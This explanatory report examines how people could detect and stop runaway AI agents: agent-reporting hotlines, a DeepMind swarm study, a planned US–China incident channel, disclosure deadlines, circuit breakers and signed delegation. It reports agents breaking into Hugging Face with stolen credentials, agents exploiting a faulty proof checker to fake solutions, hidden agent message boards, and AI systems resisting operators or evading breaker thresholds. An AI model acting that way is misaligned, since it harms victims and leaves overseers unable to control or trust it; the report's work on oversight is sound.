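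The group had weeks to organize because Conficker was set to act on a later date, which researchers could read in its code. Much of the work depended on volunteers and personal contacts. Later in 2009, ICANN created an emergency procedure that lets registries quickly get permission to depart from their contracts during a security threat, so that the next group would not have to start from nothing.

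### Hotlines for AI agents

In September 2026, safety researchers opened two hotlines through which AI agents can report other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, built the AI Contact Hotline for sandboxed agents that can read web pages but have few other ways to reach the internet. Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* explains that such an agent can write its report into the web address it requests, so the hotline's server receives the text as part of an ordinary page request.

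The other service, the AI Agent Hotline at agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access. They can file a report with a standard command and choose to make it public. People can also file reports on both sites. Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* adds that developers can give their agents instructions, copied from the site, to report credible signs of break-ins or stolen logins at once.

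Heute counted three reports from agents soon after the launch. Two were about an incident at Hugging Face, and the third was about an incident that was not yet public. If the two reports were about the July attack, they came about two months too late to stop anything.

A hotline also needs agents that are willing to use it. According to Diario Popular, only about five or six of the agents in the Hugging Face attack considered reporting it, and none did. Agents may also contact the wrong person. Schneier is a well-known security expert, but he cannot shut down other people's agents. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, he published two "vaguely coherent" e-mails he had received. One sender introduced itself as a Claude agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10.

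The hotlines' staff also can't end a run at OpenAI or block an account at a cloud provider, so they have to work out who can and persuade that company to act. Sending a report by putting it into a web address depends on a gap in the sandbox that would also let an agent send out stolen data. A company that closes the gap would have to make an exception for the hotline.

Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* warns that agents can be wrong and that someone could manipulate their reports, so people have to check each one. To illustrate the workload with invented rates, suppose agents complete a million runs a day and ten involve serious misbehaviour, which another agent notices and reports half the time. If one in 1,000 harmless runs also leads to a report, the hotline gets about 1,005 reports a day, of which only five are real.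 At ten minutes each, checking them takes nearly 170 hours a day. A hotline needs a very low rate of false reports for its staff to find the real ones in time.

### A hundred agents and a faulty proof checker

Google DeepMind has tested how agents behave when they have an approved way to complain. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, the study is titled *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* and dated September 3, 2026. The study's lead author is Davide Paglieri.

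The fullest press account is Kumari's (2026) *Can AI agents police each other?*. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. The agents had a public board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a feedback system for reporting bugs or concerns. Their instructions forbade cheating. The first accepted proof of a problem closed it to the other agents.

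The agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one of them, prover-theta, found that the checking software let an agent redefine the mathematical symbols in a problem so that the statement became trivial to prove. The software then put each accepted cheat in the library, where other agents could copy it. The method spread over about 27 minutes, and the agents used it to "solve" the remaining 34 problems.

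| Group | Share of the agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated | about 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then cheated | about 5% |
| Reported or opposed the cheating | about 24% |
| Never noticed | about 62% |

Twenty-four agents objected to the cheating and 14 cheated, although none had been instructed to look for cheating. One agent, prover-beta, discovered the trick after losing a difficult problem, warned others and filed bug reports. Another, prover-rho, tested the weakness itself before warning others on the public board. Several agents proposed sound fixes, such as checking in a separate environment that the final theorem was the one the researchers had set.

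None of this saved any of the 34 problems, because the agents couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block a cheat, and no person was watching the feedback system in real time. Someone who read the first bug report promptly could have paused submissions and probably saved some of the problems.

The experiment is a case study of one swarm, so the 24 percent figure is weak evidence of how often agents would report misbehaviour elsewhere. The result still contrasts sharply with the Hugging Face attack. One possible reason is that cheating in DeepMind's experiment took away honest agents' chance at a problem, whereas OpenAI's agents shared a goal and benefited from each other's discoveries. DeepMind's agents also had an obvious place to complain.

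DeepMind's researchers argue that companies should give agents monitored channels that the agents will want to use, because agents without them will build hidden ones. OpenAI's agents did build their own message boards, which is consistent with this argument. But if every agent in a swarm had approved channels, we can't tell from that swarm how the agents would have behaved without them.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

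In September 2026, the US and China proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents, after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, a warning might concern a rogue agent anywhere in the world, or an action by one side's automated system that the other could mistake for an attack.

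After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would create the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The White House called it a channel for "SI incidents" (Trump prefers the term "super intelligence") and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI incidents", but neither quoted passage defines an incident.

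By mid-November the channel was still unfinished. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news outlet Report, quotes Bessent as saying that the United States and China were setting up a direct line for quick notice of serious incidents involving their own models. He spoke at a New York gala on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

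Trump and Xi planned to discuss it again at the Asia-Pacific summit on November 18 and 19. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asking whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. The definition affects who should take the call. A diplomat can explain that a break-in was an accident, which may prevent retaliation, but only the company running the agents can stop them. A useful channel would therefore need to connect each government quickly to its country's AI companies.

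The line also has to stay open when relations are bad, because that is when either side might mistake a runaway agent for an attack. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended an existing hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but used it little.

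### No common line between AI laboratories

AI companies have not publicly described a standing 24-hour emergency line between their duty staff. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nine days before OpenAI contacted the company about its stolen credentials, and a good line would have shortened that gap only if someone had known whom to call. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That could help companies prepare, but it does not give them a way to wake an engineer who can end a run.

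The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is drafting a framework for reporting incidents after they happen, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of what went wrong. These records could make later incidents easier to attribute if companies can search them quickly.

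People who discover agent activity often cannot tell which company is responsible. In September 2026 volunteers were searching the web for places where agents had left messages for each other, and researchers added ten previously undisclosed websites to a report on these sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that nobody had traced most of the new sites to a company, so the volunteers could read the messages but did not know whose agents had written them. OpenAI had acknowledged only one site, a German wiki, and promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

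### How long do disclosures take?

Notification delays so far have lasted weeks. AI agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026, but the notification came only in September, roughly 9 to 17 weeks later depending on the exact dates.

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a list of publicly reported incidents in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. By October 30 the list had 59 incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 percent gave the exact model and version.

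The vendor that produced this count sells protection, so it has some interest in a worrying number. But its method probably makes the delay look shorter than it is, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed, including recent ones that companies will disclose months from now. However, the 70 days include any time before the operator noticed the problem, and they end with a public announcement, though a company may have warned its victims privately much earlier.

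Reports to regulators have stricter deadlines, at least on paper:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that have signed the code's safety chapter | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Larger organizations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
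| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours |
| US Department of Energy's emergency form | Utilities, for the most serious grid emergencies | 1 hour |

The EU's AI Act also sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, but its duties for those systems do not apply yet. The laws' definitions of incidents leave gaps too. Under California's law, for example, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that only exposes data may not qualify.

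Most of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or of its model's role in it. OpenAI learned on July 20 whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. A five-day limit starting that day would have expired 12 days after the agents' last recorded action. The deadlines are still useful because they help regulators warn other companies, look for patterns and punish negligence. Public disclosure also lets researchers study an incident and lets customers decide whom to trust.

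Neither reporting requirement replaces a call that can stop an incident in progress. PyPI quarantined the altered LiteLLM versions after about two and a half hours, so a warning sent at the 24-hour deadline would have come after the downloads had ended. The grid's one-hour deadline is also for informing the government, and utilities call their coordinator without waiting for it.

Companies also have good reasons to wait longer before disclosing a weakness publicly than before reporting it privately. Hal Lonas, technology chief at the identity company Trulioo, told IT Brew that a delay of 70 days "might as well be two years", but he accepted that the right delay depends on how long a company needs to repair the weakness. A private call reveals the weakness only to someone who can help, so there is much less reason to delay it.

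### What a call needs

The caller needs to know whom to call. That can be the organization whose agent started the chain, but one closer to the caller in the chain is often more useful, as PCCW was in 2008. The person who answers must also be able to verify who is calling. Otherwise, anyone could stop a competitor's systems by reporting a fake emergency. Recognizing the caller's voice is not enough, because AI can now imitate it. INOC-DBA's closed membership partly solves this problem.

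Someone also has to be on duty at all hours, because agents work at night and on weekends, and a line answered 40 hours a week covers only 24 percent of the time. Whoever is on duty needs permission to act before anyone has proved what is wrong, because a careful investigation can take days. The power grid operators in 2003 had telephones and staff on duty all afternoon, but no one both saw the full danger and had the authority and will to cut customers off.

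The remaining condition is time. Suppose a cascade doubles every 20 minutes, and compare a company that has prepared for a call with one that hasn't:

| Step | Without preparation | With a directory and an authorized person on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Finding out whom to call | 60 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Reaching someone | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Getting a decision | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
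| Stopping the actions | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 140 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Growth in that time | 128 times | 4 times |

The times are invented, but the time saved comes from steps a company can take in advance. The directory saves the most time, but only if the caller can find an identifying mark in the traffic to look up. If the cascade instead doubles every minute, it will double 40 times before even the prepared company's engineer can act, so the company needs an automatic brake like the grid's relays.

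## Proposals for brakes built for AI agents

Researchers have proposed several automatic brakes for AI agents, mostly modelled on exchanges' trading halts. Each brake depends on who has agreed to obey it.

### Who has agreed to the rules?

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the rules that bind all the agents in them:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Who can stop an agent |
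|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organization, which runs every agent | That organization |
| Federated governance | Several organizations together, or the operator of a marketplace they join | The agent's owner, and the operator if the rules allow it |
| Open environments | Nobody, though organizations may adopt the same standards voluntarily | The agent's owner |

An organization chooses its tier when it decides where to deploy an agent. In the hinge example, the furniture maker and its supplier could agree on rules for their agents, but the agreement would not bind the supplier's other customers or the logistics firm's subcontractors.

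For each kind of failure, Reid and colleagues list controls and the parties that can apply them. Three kinds matter most for cascades:

| What goes wrong | What an agent's owner can do | What the operator of a shared environment can do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions pass from agent to agent | Filter what agents read and write, rephrase messages between them, and give agents few permissions | Test the members' agents together, limit messages to monitored channels, and tag data with its origin |
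| Many agents react to the same signal, and their reactions set off more | Cap its own agents' actions and spending | Delay transactions, monitor all the agents, and slow or pause them |
| An agent makes a purchase its owner did not authorize | Require a person's approval for large purchases | Make both agents confirm the terms, and allow time to cancel |

Malicious instructions are already common in some places. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant them on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Filters for such instructions would not have stopped the hinge cascade, though, because it spread through ordinary prices and orders.

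A delay would have worked better. If every order had to wait half an hour, a cascade with a branching number (R) of 1.5 would take more than 50 minutes to double. A company with a directory and an authorized person on duty could stop its part in about 40 minutes. The drawback is that ordinary orders would have to wait too.

### A breaker that tightens in steps

Researchers at Google DeepMind have designed a circuit breaker for a shared market. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, imagine agents buying and selling services in a market that connects to the outside world only through monitored gateways. Their main worry is that agents working together could reach abilities that none of them has alone. The breaker would work in four steps:

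1. Monitoring software looks for warning signs. These include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over an unusual share of a resource, and agents creating new tools unusually fast.
2. The breaker first acts on the fastest agents or on one part of the market, by raising the cost of their transactions or limiting their rate.
3. In a more serious case, it pauses all non-essential activity in the whole market.
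4. After a halt, the system passes the problem on for analysis. Full operation resumes only once the problem has a diagnosis and, if necessary, is under control.

The design does not specify thresholds or fees, or define "essential activity". It also sets no time limit for a halt, so a problem that takes days to diagnose could keep the market closed for days.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose a market normally handles 10,000 transactions a minute, and its breaker trips when traffic rises 50% above that level. A cascade that starts with one action, has an R of 1.5 and produces a new generation every minute would trip the breaker after 22 minutes and about 22,400 actions.

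If a higher fee then deters one trigger in five, R falls only to 1.2 and the cascade keeps growing. If the fee deters half of all triggers, R falls to 0.75 and the cascade dies out, but only after about 22,400 more actions. A full one-minute pause would end the cascade at once if the market cancelled the waiting transactions. For a cascade this fast, the market should pause briefly without trying a higher fee first.

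A breaker set to trip at a 10 percent rise in traffic would act after 18 minutes, when only about 4,400 actions had taken place. But traffic could easily rise that much on any busy morning.

### False alarms and staged emergencies

A breaker that checks traffic once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the market halts by mistake about five times a year. If 100 platforms agreed to halt together whenever any of their breakers tripped, they would have more than one false halt a day.

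They could instead agree to halt only when two breakers tripped in the same minute. If the breakers' errors were independent, that would reduce false halts to about one every four years. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, because a big sales day can raise traffic everywhere at once.

Attackers could also trip a breaker on purpose. In the market above, they would need about 5,000 extra transactions a minute. At one cent each, that would cost $50, a small expense for a criminal who demands money to stop.

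Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the trigger conditions hidden and changing, because agents could learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. Hiding the conditions does little to stop someone trying to cause a halt, who can keep adding traffic until one happens.

Two other parts of the design would help more. Before an agent takes on high-stakes work, it must put down a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Each agent, including any created by another agent, must also have an identifier tied to a verified legal owner.

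The breaker could then count owners instead of accounts, which would make it harder to trip with many fake agents. On Moltbook, according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. But the threshold would have to be low to catch the hinge cascade, where only about a dozen customers pushed up the price.

### Should a damaged breaker disconnect everyone?

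Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for much larger emergencies, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. The plan distinguishes accidents from AI systems that deliberately resist their operators. An automatic breaker is suitable for accidents, such as a runaway chain between agents, because cutting the connections ends the problem. A resisting system could wait for the breaker to reset, so Gruetzemacher wants people to authorize increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

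The breakers for accidents would exist at three scales:

- A single organization or data center would have automatic kill switches, limits on how fast its systems make decisions, and points where a person must approve the next step.
- A national regulator could order emergency shutdowns across industries, split networks into separate parts and control the use of computing power.
- Countries would shut down systems simultaneously and cut links across borders, under rules negotiated in advance.

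Gruetzemacher argues that governments and companies could introduce breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, because stock markets, power grids and nuclear plants already have similar ones. That is plausible for a data center but seems optimistic for a worldwide scheme, because governments would have to let a shared procedure switch off systems in their own countries.

If someone compromises a breaker, Gruetzemacher wants the systems behind it to disconnect by default. For example, the breaker could send an "all clear" signal every few seconds, and the connection would stay up only while the signal arrives. Anyone who disables the breaker then also cuts the connection. Train brakes work similarly. Air pressure holds them off, so they engage if a hose breaks.

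The rule stops attackers from removing the brake, but it makes outages easier to cause, because attackers only have to interrupt the signal. Ordinary faults would also cause outages. A breaker that worked 99.9 percent of the time would disconnect everyone behind it for almost nine hours a year. That may be acceptable for agents that order hinges, but a hospital would need staff or a separate system ready to take over.

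Large shutdowns could do far more harm. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment, and that the widest shutdowns could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. A false alarm at that scale would itself be a catastrophe, so the plan generally leaves the decision to order such shutdowns to humans. It also calls for stronger food, medicine and power supplies, partly so that leaders would be less afraid to order a necessary shutdown.

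After a halt, systems would restart in a "safe mode" for checks before returning to normal work. This would give a company time to find and cancel orders left over from the cascade. Tomašev and colleagues add that stopping an agent must also stop any work it has passed to other agents, so somebody has to track who delegated what.

### How a recipient could learn whose agent is acting

A digital signature can show who sent a message. The sender signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Signed delegation also shows what the sender's agent may do. For the furniture maker, it could work like this:

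1. The furniture maker signs a statement that its agent may place hardware orders of up to $1,000 each until 6 p.m. The statement includes an emergency telephone number.
2. The agent attaches the statement to every order and signs the order with its own key.
3. The supplier's system checks both signatures, the limit and the time before it accepts the order.
4. If the agent passes work to a helper agent, it signs a second statement that gives the helper the same authority or less. The helper attaches both statements to its orders.

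If a normal order costs $400, the mistaken one costs $4,000. The supplier's system would have refused it, so the cascade would not have started.

The signatures would have been much less useful if the order had been within the limit, because the other customers' agents reacted to the supplier's price, not to a message from the furniture maker. Each of their orders would have carried its own owner's signature, and nothing would have connected it to the original mistake. Signed delegation lets a recipient trace work that one agent hands to another, but not a reaction to a public price.

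Withdrawing permission is also difficult. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A signed statement can likewise stay in use after it stops being valid, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone about the change without a central provider.

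Decentralized identity schemes use credentials that expire quickly, to limit what an agent can do after its owner withdraws permission. An agent that acts once a minute could take up to 1,440 more actions if its credential lasts 24 hours, but only ten if it lasts ten minutes.

Short-lived credentials could serve as a brake across platforms. If the issuer stopped renewing a runaway agent's credential, every platform that checked credentials would refuse the agent within ten minutes, even if none of them had detected the cascade. But an outage at the issuer would stop all its customers' agents just as quickly.

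### What is in use now

Payment companies already use some of these ideas. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026 and lets some bank customers authorize an AI agent to buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can see that an agent made the payment, so in an emergency a bank could in principle hold agents' payments while letting people's own payments through. Visa and Stripe have introduced similar systems.

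Web Bot Auth lets agents sign their requests to websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can check these signatures. The signature identifies OpenAI rather than the customer who gave the agent its task, but OpenAI can stop the agent's run.

No comparable system covers agents in general. The technical standards are mature, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted organization that issues credentials to agents. They would like an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automated security certificates to websites.

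A basic Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that someone controls a domain name, but that may be enough in an emergency, because a recipient who knows the domain can write to its standard "abuse" or "security" address. A court would also need to know the legal owner.

Anyone can run an agent on their own computer without an identifier, and nobody can force them to get one. A platform could set lower limits for unidentified agents or hold their orders for approval, but an agent can pretend to be a person. The tests websites use to detect programs annoy people and increasingly fail to stop capable agents. Agents can also use stolen credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Identifiers will therefore help most with accidents, where the owner has no reason to hide.

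### One failure and six blocked agents

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulates a brake for the agents of a single financial institution. The simulation has 17 invented agents and 15 links, each showing that one agent uses another's output. The brake blocks any agent that depends, directly or through other agents, on an agent that has failed a test.

They then made the trade execution agent fail. The brake blocked the six agents that depended on it, and the other ten continued to work. Applying the same rule to their graph gives different results for other failures:

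| Agent that fails | Other agents blocked |
|---|---|
| Trade execution | 6 |
| Credit decisions | 4 |
| Portfolio risk | 4 |
| Capital reporting | 3 |
| Average over all 17 agents | about 1.5 |

The result of six follows from the example's setup, since the researchers chose the links, the rule and the agent that failed. They also prove that their rule always blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure, which is a useful guarantee for a company that wants to contain a fault without stopping everything. But the simulation didn't run a language model and doesn't model time, so it can't show how often real agents fail, how quickly their errors spread, or whether a brake would act before other agents had used the bad output.

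The guarantee also depends on a complete list of links. If the institution left out the link between the agent that monitors trading limits and the agent that sends alerts about them, the brake would block only four agents. The alert agent and another that depends on it would keep working with suspect data. A single institution can try to list all its links, but in a cascade across organizations, each company knows only its own.

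Blocking can also remove protection. Three of the six blocked agents monitor trading limits, calculate how much the institution could lose if a trading partner failed, and send alerts when limits are broken. The institution would lose much of its automatic monitoring of trading risk just after its trade execution agent had failed, and would need people or a separate system to take over.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also tested an alarm for changes in an agent's stated reasoning. With one common way of setting the threshold, the alarm flagged about 90 percent of normal agents in the highest-risk group. That method compared two samples of 250 records, but live monitoring used samples of only 100, which vary more. After the researchers corrected this mismatch, the alarm flagged all seven agents they had altered and none of the ten normal ones.

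That perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform in real use, because the "reasoning" consisted of computer-generated numbers and the researchers had made the alterations large. Their corrected settings also allow false flags in 5 percent of checks for the highest-risk agents, 1 percent for the middle group and 10 percent for the lowest. If all 17 agents were normal, each round of checks would produce about one false flag. Most would only lead to human review, since the system blocks an agent only after a larger or longer-lasting change.

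### Who would run a brake across many platforms?

No organization can halt a cascade that spreads through several shared platforms. Reid and colleagues note that many of the parts exist, including market halts, ways to withdraw bad software releases, and teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. But no standards body has brought the platforms together to combine these parts, and it is unclear what legal protection a platform would have if its halt interrupted other companies' business.

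Reid and colleagues also find that no one can issue and cancel identifiers for all agents on the open internet, or monitor them all for early signs of trouble. No reputation system in use reliably resists owners who create fake agents to praise their own. They argue that systems for these three jobs will be cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on arrangements without them.

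A central operator would solve the coordination problem, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central controls and disable the brakes or use them as a weapon. They want several independent bodies to have the authority to investigate and intervene.

The platforms could also keep separate breakers and agree to share alarms. Not all of them would have to take part. If a cascade with an R of 1.5 spreads evenly through five platforms and two of them stop every trigger, R falls to 0.9 and the cascade eventually dies out. With an R of 3, four of the five would have to act.

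This works only if the agents don't switch to the platforms that stay open. If two platforms halt and their agents send the same orders through the other three, R returns to 1.5. The open platforms would therefore have to be able to recognize the redirected orders and be willing to refuse them, even though that means turning away new business.
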